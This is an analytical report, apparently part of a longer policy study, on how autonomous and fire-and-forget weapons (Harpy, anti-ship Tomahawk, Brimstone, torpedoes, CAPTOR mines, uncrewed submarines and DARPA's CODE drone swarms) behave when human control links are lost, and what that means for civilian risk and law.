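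Better evidence will be hard to get. When the Molniya still transmitted video, Ukrainian specialists could intercept the video and study how the drone locked on to its target. If a drone has no radio, investigators have only its wreckage to study, and they learn most from drones that fail to explode.

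## Missiles and loitering munitions that home on their own

In 1945 the US Navy attacked ships with the Bat, a glide bomb that steered itself to its target by radar. The heat-seeking Sidewinder missile followed in 1958. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), written by a former US deputy defence secretary, calls both fire-and-forget weapons, meaning that they need nothing further from the crew after launch.

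Armed forces wanted weapons that home on their own partly because outside guidance tends to fail late in an attack. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2* describes this problem in missiles that ships fire at aircraft. In semi-active homing, the ship's radar illuminates the aircraft and the missile follows the reflection. If the aircraft dives below the ship's horizon, the reflection stops, but a missile with its own radar can keep following the aircraft. The US Navy's Phoenix, a fighter-launched missile with a range of about 100 miles, used outside illumination for most of its flight and its own radar at the end. FPV drones with lock-on guidance similarly rely on outside control for most of the flight and guide themselves at the end.

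### Locking on before or after launch

In lock-on before launch, the weapon's seeker (the sensor it steers by) finds the target while the weapon is still on its aircraft or launcher. The crew can check that the seeker is tracking the intended target. In lock-on after launch, the crew fires toward a place and the seeker searches for the target when it arrives. This allows attacks over the horizon, but nobody sees what the seeker has found.

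US policy still treats a weapon that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will see only targets an operator has selected. Whether the procedures do this depends on how wide an area the seeker scans, how old the crew's information is and what else is nearby.

The operator may also select a group of targets and let the weapon choose individual ones within it. The CBU-105, which US forces used in Iraq in 2003, flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which picks its own vehicle. They cover an area of about 460 by 150 metres and strike within seconds. As Work points out, supervising them individually would take 40 operators.

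### Following a radar's own signal

An anti-radiation weapon steers toward an enemy radar by following its transmissions. Different types of radar send out pulses at different frequencies and in different rhythms, so the weapon can identify a target by comparing its signal with a stored list, and ignore signals that don't match.

The weapon also has an advantage in range. The radar's pulse spreads out on its way to the weapon, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. The weapon receives the pulse directly, so the signal it detects weakens only with the square of distance. At twice the distance, the weapon receives a quarter of the signal, while the radar receives a sixteenth of the echo. Jammers also have to transmit, so a similar seeker can home on them.

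The crew can respond by switching the radar off. US pilots announce the launch of an anti-radiation missile with the codeword "Magnum", and a pilot's account in Smithsonian Magazine reports that Iraqi crews who overheard it often shut down their radars. Late in the Gulf War, pilots commonly made the call when a missile radar locked on to them. A missile in flight can wait only minutes for the radar to come back on, while a loitering munition can wait for hours.

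### Harpy and Harop

The Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" in the brochure *HARPY* (2025). According to IAI, a crew can launch it from a truck or ship without knowing where the enemy's radars are. It flies to its search area, waits for a transmission it can identify as an enemy radar, and dives on the source. The newer version can stay in the air for nine hours, according to the Fandom wiki page *IAI Harpy NG*.

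No person picks the individual radar that the Harpy attacks, so it is an autonomous weapon under the US definition. It needs no control link to attack, so jamming one would not stop it. If radar crews keep their radars off to avoid it, the attackers still benefit, because their aircraft can pass while the air defences cannot detect them.

Militaries could accept a weapon that homes on radar signals by itself because few civilian objects transmit anything like an air-defence radar. But the signal carries no information about what is near the radar. In the nine hours a Harpy can stay airborne, a truck-mounted radar can move into a town and park beside a hospital. The Harpy has no camera to show the hospital, and the commander would be relying on information from before the launch. IAI's brochure doesn't cover what a Harpy does if no radar ever transmits.

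The Harop, a larger weapon based on the Harpy, carries a camera and can attack things that emit no signal, such as tanks, command posts and supply depots. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) also lists nine hours of endurance, but says an operator supervises the attack and can call it off, which IAI presents as a way to avoid collateral damage. The operator can select targets throughout the flight over a satellite link, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. While the link works, the operator can make the final decision seconds before impact.

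Airforce Technology reports that the Harop can also home on radar signals, so the contrast between the two weapons is not absolute. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to satellite-navigation jamming, but that immunity doesn't protect the control link, and the brochure doesn't specify what a Harop does when it loses contact with its operator.

IAI's smaller Mini Harpy has a camera and a radar-seeking receiver. IAI offers it with a person in control or with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of fixed and moving targets "of all types". If that includes targets the weapon finds by camera alone, the Mini Harpy can operate without either the narrow target signature the Harpy needs or the operator the Harop needs. Jamming would then give its users a reason to switch to the automatic mode.

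### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In the early 1980s the US Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile for attacking Soviet warships up to 460 km away. The launch crew fired it in the general direction of a ship. According to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile began a snaking search some distance short of the ship's expected position. It detected enemy radar signals with a passive receiver and locked on with its own radar. A training text from Navy Advancement adds that the radar search started at a programmed distance.

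The missile took about 31 minutes to fly 460 km at 880 km/h. A warship moving at 30 knots can travel 29 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,650 square kilometres. The crew's information was also out of date before they fired. *Tomahawk Part 2*, on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, puts the delay between sensor and ship at usually less than an hour. A full hour's delay would increase the circle's radius to 85 km and its area more than eightfold.

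The blog also reports a simulation from the 1980s in which crews fired 139 of these missiles. Only 17 hit the intended ship, far short of the Navy's goal of 90 per cent. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, and eight hit neutral ones. An admiral fighting a whole fleet might have accepted half the missiles hitting some enemy ship, but about one hit in ten was on a neutral vessel. The blog doesn't describe the scenario, but the results would presumably have been worse with more ships in the area.

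The simulation also shows how hard it is to classify such a weapon. A person chose one ship, which sounds semi-autonomous, but the seeker usually locked on to a different one. Work lists the missile among autonomous weapons because it could search an area for a target whose exact position nobody knew.

Before the missile entered service, a report by Congress's audit office, *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (GAO, 1981), found that the fleet's ability to detect, classify and target ships over the horizon was "seriously limited", and that identification was especially weak. Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, blame the missile's short career on the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away.

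The Navy withdrew the anti-ship Tomahawk in the early 1990s and converted the missiles for use against land targets. Filipoff thinks this was a mistake because, even at the distances where the Navy could find targets, the Tomahawk would have far outranged the Harpoon, the anti-ship missile the fleet kept. He also rejects the argument that seekers of the time were unsuited to waters where hostile and neutral ships mixed. The end of the Cold War had removed the Soviet fleet as the main target, so doubt about telling hostile ships from neutral ones was probably only part of the reason for the withdrawal.

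A 1992 article from the U.S. Naval Institute observed that nobody could recall a cruise missile in flight. The Navy later added a satellite link to the Tomahawk, and since 2004 crews have been able to redirect newer versions in flight. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, the missile's modernisation includes a new anti-ship version and upgraded communications. The Navy also has LRASM, an anti-ship missile that can search for, classify and strike ships with minimal outside support, according to 19FortyFive's *The Harpoon Era Is Over*.

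### The attack on a Patriot radar in 2003

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the radar of a US Patriot air-defence battery locked on to an American F-16 about 50 km south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at it. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a US Central Command statement that the Associated Press reported the next day.

Pilots had good reason to fear the Patriots, one of which had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew members. Allied crews repeatedly had to manoeuvre hard and radio for help to make a Patriot battery break its lock, according to the historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. In early April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy jet. The batteries had mistaken both the Tornado and the Navy jet for enemy missiles, according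 to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

The anti-radiation missile hit a transmitting radar, as its designers intended, so any mistake came before launch. An expert cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* suggests that the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi, and says that he did the right thing. The pilot had full authority over the weapon but very little time, and he apparently believed that someone was about to fire at him.

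A weapon that searched on its own might have done better or worse. It could have ignored the Patriot if its list had held only Iraqi radar types. But where both sides operate the same model, as Russia and Ukraine do with some Soviet-designed systems, the signal does not identify whose radar it is. The attackers must then know where their own radars are and keep the weapon away from them. Central Command responded to the incident by looking for changes in procedure.

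### Why Britain added a laser to Brimstone

Brimstone is a British air-launched missile that entered service in March 2005. Its designers intended it for massed formations of armoured vehicles, which it could find and hit using its radar seeker, without help from the crew. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the targets were more often insurgents in ordinary vehicles. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much the same to such a seeker as a pickup truck full of fighters. The rules of engagement there required a person to watch the attack until impact, which made the missile unusable.

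In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent request for a second seeker, according to CSIS, and the modified missile entered service in 2008. The new seeker follows a laser spot that someone in an aircraft or on the ground keeps pointed at the target. FlightGlobal reported that the change would give the missile a "man-in-the-loop" function and reduce the risk of hitting the wrong thing. If a civilian approaches, the person aiming the laser can move the spot to empty ground and the missile will normally follow it.

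The laser is in effect an optical control link, which is immune to radio jamming but needs a clear view of the target. The aircraft may also have to stay within reach of the enemy's air defences. That risk was small in Afghanistan, where the insurgents had few weapons that could threaten a fast jet, but it would be much greater against Russia.

Britain kept the original mode. FlightGlobal later reported that most of the country's Brimstones still had only the radar seeker. MBDA's datasheet, *Brimstone* (2025), lists options for laser guidance, combined laser and radar guidance, and fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. MBDA's *Precision Attack Weapon* advertises human control as a way to meet "restrictive rules of engagement", which implies that a customer with looser rules could do without that control.

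The table compares five of these weapons.

| Weapon | Link lost, and when | Who chooses the target | Last human decision to impact | If it finds no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Needs no control link | Software, from among enemy radars in its search area | Up to about nine hours | Not stated |
| Harop | Control link, when jammed | An operator using the camera | Seconds, while the link works | Not stated |
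| Anti-ship Tomahawk, 1980s | No control link after launch | A person chose a ship; the seeker could lock on to another | About half an hour | Searched in a snaking pattern; what followed is not stated |
| Anti-radiation missile, 2003 | No control link after launch | The pilot | A few minutes at most | Likely to miss if the radar shuts down |
| Brimstone in laser mode | Laser spot, if something blocks the view | The person aiming the laser | Almost none | Not stated |

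### The argument from precedent

Work draws a general rule from this history. In his view, the use of a weapon meets the standard of human judgement if the attack follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. The weapon can then carry out the remaining steps without supervision, within limits on the kind of target, the area and the time.

Work agrees with Horowitz and Scharre that not every attack needs a working communications link. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, proposed in 2014 that operators must always be able to suspend or abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre answer that nobody has ever been able to abort a thrown rock. Work adds that such a rule could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which miss more often and may kill more civilians.

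This objection is strong against a rule for all weapons but weaker against a rule for weapons that search for targets, because a shell that nobody can recall also cannot pick a new target. A commander who launches a Harpy, by contrast, has to foresee what might be beside any radar that transmits anywhere in the search area over several hours.

Weapons that search for their own targets also have a much shorter record than the "eight decades" of autonomous functions that Work cites. Most of his examples home on a target or group that a person selected. His two examples of weapons that search an area are the anti-ship Tomahawk, which nobody fired in combat, and LOCAAS, a small American munition that never entered service. The Harpy may have a combat record, but IAI claims "unmatched mission success" in its brochure without giving figures.

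LOCAAS is the most relevant precedent for a drone that hunts vehicles. It could fly 70 miles, search about 160 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers, and attack anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack. The Pentagon chose not to field the weapon with or without a link, at a time when it did not face the kind of jamming now common in Ukraine.

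Critics can accept the older weapons and still deny that they justify newer ones. A simple estimate shows why narrow limits matter:

expected false targets = area searched × civilian objects per square kilometre × share that the software wrongly accepts

Suppose LOCAAS searched its 160 square kilometres over farmland with 10 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its software mistook one in 1,000 for a target. It would find 1.6 false targets on average. If the anti-ship Tomahawk searched 2,650 square kilometres of ocean with one merchant ship per 500 square kilometres, and mistook one in 20 for a target, it would find about 0.27. The sea search would produce a sixth as many false targets, despite covering 16 times the area with software that errs 50 times as often.

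Almost no civilian objects normally emit a signal that matches the Harpy's targets, so even a long search adds little risk that it will mistake one for a radar. A camera over a village, however, picks up hundreds of things that resemble a military truck. The Harpy is therefore a much better precedent for another radar-hunting weapon than for a drone that recognises vehicles by their appearance.

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that human control has already eroded in weapons that operate within strict limits. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined the failures of four in detail. As designers automated more tasks, operators went from controlling the systems to watching them, often with too little time or information to question a target. Each new system then made a smaller human role seem normal. On this view, the use of such weapons by many states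 is a reason to examine them rather than evidence that they are acceptable.

Their evidence comes from supervised systems that have to react to incoming aircraft and missiles in seconds. A Harpy's crew has much more time before launch, so the findings do not apply directly to it. But the Patriot is also one of Work's examples. It killed three allied airmen within two weeks, so his statement that such weapons have been used "safely and reliably" needs more qualification than he gives it.

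Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how a system selects targets, know the situation and can question the system's choices. They also want operators to be able to abort. Before launch, a Harpy's crew could understand how the weapon selects targets and perhaps know the situation, but they cannot question a choice that it will make hours later.

Work expects better software to reduce mistakes. He cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and human operators made most of those errors. The figure is a good reason not to assume that a person will choose correctly, but it doesn't show that a weapon would have chosen better alone. The same software could instead help a pilot check a target before firing.

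## Torpedoes and sea mines

Navies built weapons that work out of contact long before anyone jammed a drone, because seawater blocks most communication by itself. It conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. A radio signal loses nearly two-thirds of its field strength each time it travels about

250 ÷ √f metres

through the sea, where *f* is the frequency in hertz. At 900 million hertz, a typical FPV frequency, that distance is about a centimetre. At 10,000 hertz it is 2.5 metres, so a submarine 20 metres down receives about a three-thousandth of the signal strength just below the surface. It can still pick up a powerful transmitter on shore, but has no room for an antenna large enough to answer. Signals at such low frequencies can carry slow text but not voice, according to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021).

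Radio links between underwater devices work over about 10 metres and optical links over 50 to 100, according to *A Survey of Rate-optimal Power Domain NOMA with Enabling Technologies* (2019). Longer distances require sound, which travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres per second. The survey *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018) concludes that the resulting delay makes sound a poor choice for real-time control. If an uncrewed vehicle is 15 km from its operator, its report takes 10 seconds to arrive and the operator's order takes another 10 to reach the vehicle. A ship moving at 30 knots travels about 310 metres in those 20 seconds. At 100 km, the exchange takes more than two minutes.

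Sound also carries little data. The table uses typical rates from *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) to show how long it takes to send a 50-kilobyte image or a 200-byte report of a target's position, speed and type. The times do not include how long the sound takes to travel.

| Distance | Typical data rate | Short report | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
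| Up to 1 km | Up to 100 kilobits per second | 0.02 s | 4 s |
| 1 to 5 km | About 20 | 0.08 s | 20 s |
| 5 to 100 km | About 10 | 0.16 s | 40 s |
| Over 100 km | 1 or less | 1.6 s or more | Nearly 7 minutes or more |

Ordinary live video needs around a million bits per second, far more than any of these links can carry. Echoes and the vehicle's own movement often slow them further. But an order to fire or hold fire would fit easily. An operator could also request a recording of the target. Ten seconds of sound, compressed to 160,000 bits, would take 16 seconds to send at the 10-kilobit rate, and a trained listener might recognise the ship from it. A further obstacle is that an enemy may hear the transmission.

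### Homing and wire-guided torpedoes

Work begins his history of autonomous functions in American weapons with Fido, a torpedo that aircraft first dropped on German submarines in May 1943. Underwater microphones around its middle picked up a submarine's noise, and the torpedo steered toward it. The aircrew chose the submarine but could not control Fido once it was in the water.

The US Navy later built about 400 torpedoes of a type derived partly from Fido. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, a submarine's crew set how far and in what direction the torpedo ran before it began searching, the depths between which it searched, and whether it circled left or right. The crew sent these settings through a cable that was cut at launch. The torpedo could run 13.7 km at 27 knots, so the last human decision came up to 16 minutes before impact.

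The settings limited the harm the torpedo could do while out of contact. The initial run presumably kept it from homing on the submarine that had fired it, and a deep enough upper limit would have kept it below the hulls of surface ships. Within those limits it could home on any suitable sound, including one from a different submarine.

A wire-guided torpedo stays connected to its submarine by a thin wire that unwinds as it travels, like the cable on a fibre-optic drone. The crew can steer the torpedo using the submarine's larger sonar, switch targets or stop the attack. At an assumed 40 knots, a torpedo takes about eight minutes to cover 10 km, and a ship moving at 20 knots travels 5 km in that time. Without corrections, the crew would have to predict the ship's course before firing.

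The wire linking a torpedo to its submarine can snap if the submarine manoeuvres sharply, and a crew under attack may cut it to get away. The torpedo then carries on with its own sonar and the last instructions it received. If it is already tracking the ship the crew picked, losing the wire matters little, as when an FPV drone loses radio after locking onto a target. If it is still several kilometres short, it has to search and may find another ship. There seems to be no public account of how modern torpedoes choose between two ships after the wire breaks.

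### CAPTOR and Hammerhead

The US Navy fielded the CAPTOR mine in 1979 for use against Soviet submarines. Aircraft, submarines or surface ships laid it in deep water, anchored to the seabed. After an arming delay, it waited for the sound of a hostile submarine and released a homing torpedo. It ignored surface ships and the sound signatures of friendly submarines, according to VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine*.

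People chose where to lay a CAPTOR mine, which sounds it should respond to and when it became active. The mine's software then selected the individual submarine to attack, which makes CAPTOR an autonomous weapon under the US definition. The mine needed no control link and kept waiting if no submarine came, so the last human decision could come long before the attack, perhaps while the two countries were still at peace.

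Work judges that the risk of a mistake was extremely low. He argues that there were no civilian objects in the depths where CAPTOR operated, that the mine ignored surface ships, and that friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. These are good reasons, but the last depends on people sharing accurate information. An allied submarine already on patrol has to receive the warning through the same poor communications. A neutral submarine may never get one, and if it is the same model as an enemy's, its sound may not reveal whose it is.

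CAPTOR has since left service. The US Navy chose General Dynamics Mission Systems to develop a replacement, Hammerhead (Scott, *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*). Like CAPTOR, Hammerhead holds a torpedo on a mooring until it detects a submarine, but it is meant to cover a larger area. The Navy asked for five prototypes, with an option for up to 80 more, and wants an uncrewed underwater vehicle to lay the mines, secretly if necessary.

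Laying mines from an underwater vehicle could weaken the safeguard of knowing where the mines are. The vehicle cannot receive satellite navigation signals while submerged, so errors in its estimated position grow between fixes. If it is a kilometre off when it lays a mine, the mine will be a kilometre from its charted position. Scott does not mention any way to switch Hammerhead off remotely, which would matter if a ceasefire began while the mines were active.

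### Uncrewed submarines with weapons

On 13 September 2026, the Royal Navy's uncrewed submarine Excalibur, which is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes, fired an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a test range in Scotland. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reports that neither Britain nor the United States had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine before. The trial was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that the torpedo was an exercise version, and *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (Barrett, 2026) calls the test a proof of concept.

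The trial showed that an American torpedo and a British vehicle could work together mechanically, electrically and in software. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reports that Excalibur carried a system to fire and control the torpedo. In their published statements, officials do not explain whether a person gave the final order or how such an order would reach a submerged vehicle in wartime. The next phase, Project Cutlass, will use a different vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, and cover command and control as well as tactical use.

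Britain's stated policy could allow several levels of human control. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence* reproduces a government answer, apparently from before September 2022, that Britain has no "fully autonomous" weapons and does not intend to develop them. The answer also promises "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" across a system's life whenever Britain deploys "autonomous weapon systems". Having a person approve each shot would clearly satisfy that promise, but it might also be enough for officers to set the search area and target types before the vehicle leaves port. Britain plans a class of large uncrewed submarines, the Type 93, for the North Atlantic but has not decided how many to build, according to UK Defence Journal's *No numbers yet for Navy's giant uncrewed submarines*.

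Australia is further ahead with its vehicles but no more open about their weapons. In September 2025 it announced a A$1.7 billion contract with Anduril for dozens of Ghost Sharks, uncrewed submarines for surveillance and strike. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said he would be "a little coy" about what they could do, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025). At the end of October, the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, called strike a critical part of the vehicle's purpose, according to the department's *Ghost Shark and AUKUS* (2025), but he did not explain who would authorise an attack. The navy has since begun to move Ghost Shark from testing to operational use, in a unit with its own control centre, according to Army Recognition's *Australian Navy fields Ghost Shark XL AUV*.

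With a working link, an underwater vehicle can be controlled from very far away. Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, writes that the AUKUS partners operated a British underwater vehicle from Australia during a 2025 exercise. A vehicle near the surface can raise an antenna and use a satellite, but this makes it easier to find, so its commander has to choose between staying in contact and staying hidden even if nobody is jamming.

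The table gives the answers for these weapons, using the range and speed of the post-war torpedo for the first row.

| Weapon | Link lost, and when | Who chooses the target | Last human decision to impact | If it finds no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early homing torpedo | Settings cable, at launch | The crew, though the torpedo may home on another vessel | Up to 16 minutes | Circles, presumably until its battery runs out |
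| Wire-guided torpedo | Wire, if it snaps or the crew cuts it | The crew; after a break, possibly the torpedo | Seconds with the wire; minutes without | Searches with its own sonar |
| CAPTOR | Needs no control link | Software, from among passing submarines | Not stated; potentially very long | Keeps waiting |
| Excalibur with a Mk 48 | Radio, when submerged; sound may still carry short messages | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

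### The 1907 rules on stray weapons

States agreed rules for naval weapons beyond anyone's control more than a century ago. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 deals mainly with automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, bans three kinds of weapon:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
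- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

The time limit also restricts how far a mine can drift while it is still dangerous. In a current of one metre per second, an unanchored mine travels 3.6 km in an hour. Article 1 sets no such limit for an anchored mine, which stays where its owner can warn ships about it, but the warning becomes useless if the mooring breaks. Under Article 3, if anchored mines are no longer under surveillance, their owner must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

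These rules require a weapon's makers to build in a safe response to loss of control, an idea that has returned in the UN talks as self-deactivation. The rules do not require anyone to supervise the weapon when it strikes, or require a mine to distinguish a warship from a fishing boat, which a contact mine cannot do.

The treaty applies only if every state fighting in a war is a party to it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty's history, it has never strictly applied in any war, and it excludes modern influence mines, which react to a ship's sound, magnetism or pressure without contact. The article concludes that the convention has still shaped customary law, the rules that bind states through their accepted practice.

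CAPTOR is an influence mine, so the treaty's mine rules do not strictly cover it. The torpedo it releases still seems to fall under the torpedo rule, but "missed" is harder to define for a homing torpedo than for the straight-running torpedoes of 1907. If a homing torpedo passes its target and turns for another attempt, it may have missed, or the attack may still be under way. If it then finds a different ship, the problem is the same as when a drone loses one truck and hits another. An armed uncrewed submarine is neither a mine nor a torpedo, so the convention does not require it to stop searching for targets when it loses contact.

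### A sparse sea and a crowded land

Autonomous weapons are much better suited to the deep ocean than to a road or village. Few civilian submarines operate there, and a military submarine can have a distinctive sound. Depth separates submarines from surface traffic, whereas military and civilian trucks share roads. Bystanders also can't walk up to a submerged submarine during an attack.

But navies often want mines in straits and near ports, because enemy ships have to pass there. Suppose a mine stays active for 180 days and its software mistakes one civilian ship in 10,000 for a target. The expected number of false targets is 0.018 if one civilian ship passes each day, and 0.9 if 50 pass each day. A single mistake could sink a ferry with hundreds of people aboard.

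Surface targets are also harder to identify by sound. Some warships use engines similar to those of merchant ships. Sound alone may not reveal that a vessel is a hospital ship, has surrendered or is picking up survivors. A crewed submarine can sometimes check through its periscope, and an uncrewed one could raise an antenna to send an image, though doing so is risky.

CAPTOR is therefore a weak precedent for letting an uncrewed submarine fire a Mk 48 at targets it chooses itself, because the Mk 48 can attack surface ships as well as submarines. Limiting the vehicle to submerged military targets in deep water would preserve most of the conditions that made CAPTOR relatively safe. A navy that also wanted to attack surface ships could require the vehicle to contact an operator first, and accept that it might be detected or lose the target while waiting for a reply.

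## Drone swarms and uncrewed combat aircraft built to work without communications

Heavy jamming may leave an aircraft with a link to its operator almost as slow as a submerged submarine's. In April 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, asked companies to design for that condition from the start. It called the programme Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, or CODE. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014), the agency planned to spend about $54 million over three phases on software that would let existing drones work as a team despite jamming.

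DARPA said in a 2015 notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, that missiles could not adapt to a changing situation and that drones depended too heavily on large crews. It wanted one person to command a group of uncrewed aircraft, a term that in this programme included cruise missiles and decoys.

### Approving targets from still pictures

DARPA told CODE's developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second to the commander, as Scharre reports in *Army of None* (2018). That is about the speed of a dial-up modem in the 1990s. The time needed to send a picture is

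time in seconds = size in kilobytes × 8 ÷ link speed in kilobits per second

A link that carries 50 kilobits per second can send a 25-kilobyte picture in four seconds, or 15 pictures a minute. Live video at 2 megabits per second would need 40 times that capacity. Scharre writes that pictures of 10 to 20 kilobytes look fuzzy, but that an untrained person can still make out trucks or military vehicles in them.

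The slower link is also harder to jam, because a spread-spectrum radio that sends a fortieth of the data over the same band can tolerate roughly 40 times as much noise. In free space, the same jammer has to come about six times closer to cut the link.

Scharre describes a DARPA video from May 2016 that shows how a person could approve targets this way. The operator draws a box on a map and orders a group of aircraft to find and destroy the anti-aircraft guns inside it. When the aircraft find something, they suggest what it is and the operator confirms the identification, which does not yet permit an attack. The aircraft then send a strike plan for a target that the software identifies, with 90 per cent confidence, as an SA-12 air-defence missile system. The plan includes a photograph and a diagram of the expected damage. A hospital lies just outside the damage area. The operator looks at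 the plan and approves it by clicking "Yes".

A weapon used like this is semi-autonomous under the US definition, because a person selects each target. But the operator relies on the software for the damage estimate and sees only the objects the software has picked out. If the software's confidence figures are accurate, one in ten identifications made with 90 per cent confidence will be wrong, and the operator has to catch the error from a small, fuzzy photograph.

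The operator in the video commands four groups of two to four aircraft, or up to 16 in all. At 50 kilobits per second, sending one picture from each of the 16 would take 64 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to study each strike plan, one person can decide on only three a minute, a fifth of what the link can carry.

A still picture also goes out of date. The aircraft could send another shortly before the strike, but sending it takes four seconds, and the operator might need five more to notice a civilian and cancel. That nine-second delay is similar to the eight-second gap when an FPV drone locks on from 200 metres. If jamming cuts the link to 5 kilobits per second, the picture alone takes 40 seconds to send.

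DARPA did not commit to having a person approve every target. In a second video that Scharre describes, one team of aircraft breaks off to attack an important target that appears unexpectedly, while the commander watches and can step in. Scharre classes this as a supervised autonomous weapon. DARPA's programme page, *CODE*, describes a supervisor who would "approve or disapprove" the team's proposals, but also aircraft that would engage targets "as appropriate under established rules of engagement". Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible, told Scharre that the need for individual approval would depend on those rules, which commanders might relax in a major war.

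### What CODE's flight tests showed

Lockheed Martin and Raytheon first flew the CODE software on small Tigershark drones at China Lake in California. It controlled the drones' direction, altitude, speed and sensors. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the work, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018).

Later that year, a three-week test in Arizona combined up to six real aircraft with 24 simulated ones. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that a human commander set the objectives, and that when the aircraft lost communications and satellite navigation, they kept to the mission plan "without live human direction". They searched for and engaged both planned targets and others that appeared during the mission. In the final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft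 and up to 14 simulated ones made four runs, again without communications and GPS for part of the time.

Before CODE, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). The CODE aircraft could instead coordinate a new plan with each other. The tests are good evidence that this worked on real aircraft. However, the targets and threats in the final demonstration were virtual, and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA's announcements give no figures for how many targets the aircraft found or how often they chose a wrong one.

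They also leave open who approved the new targets when the link was down. Without live direction, the software must have selected them itself, perhaps within limits the commander had set earlier. With real missiles, that would have made the aircraft autonomous weapons. Tousley accepted that a swarm might carry out its mission against the wrong target, and told Scharre he worried most about whether anyone could test such systems well enough to trust them. DARPA handed the software to the US Navy's aviation command in 2019.

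### Why a swarm needs links among its members

Drones in a swarm have to communicate with one another even if none of them needs an operator. Suppose ten drones each find the same ten trucks and pick one at random. On average they will hit only 6.5 trucks, because some drones choose the same one. If they all prefer the largest truck, they may hit only that one. A planner can prevent this by giving each drone its own stretch of road before launch, but if defenders shoot one down, the other drones have no signal telling them to cover the gap.

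Aircraft also locate targets together. An infrared camera on its own can measure the direction of a distant aircraft but not its distance. Two aircraft several kilometres apart can calculate the distance by comparing directions. They need a communications link and accurate knowledge of their own positions to do this, so jamming satellite navigation also harms their cooperation. If each aircraft's estimate of its own position is off by 400 metres, a target position that one passes to the other may be wrong by as much as 800 metres.

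DARPA hoped that views from several angles would improve identification as well. On the earlier road with five military trucks among 100, the software mistook about five civilian trucks for military ones. If two aircraft have to agree, and their errors are independent, the expected number of mistaken trucks falls to about 0.24, while the aircraft still recognise 4.5 of the five military trucks. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two copies of the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If jamming cuts the link between the aircraft, they can no longer check each other's identifications and have to hold fire or accept more errors.

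The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American airpower think tank, describes the same problem in crewed forces. Jamming the radio networks that carry target data makes it harder to combine readings from different sensors and to track a target accurately. In Ukraine, Russian jamming has at times forced units back to voice messages and couriers.

Links within a swarm are harder to jam than the link to a distant operator. Tousley contrasted jamming a link 1,000 miles long with jamming one between two missiles flying 300 metres apart. In the first worked example, the drone lost contact with its operator 1.6 km from the target. With the same radios and jammer, two drones 300 metres apart could exchange messages until they were about 95 metres from the target.

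For about a minute, then, the drones could divide up the targets while the operator had no way to call them off. A chain of drones could relay the operator's orders, but bridging 5 km would take 16 drones spaced 300 metres apart. An order to stop might also reach only eight drones out of ten, and the other two would attack. Scott Wierzbanowski, who managed CODE in its final years, said the hardest part of the programme was keeping the aircraft working together in degraded conditions.

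### The US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen

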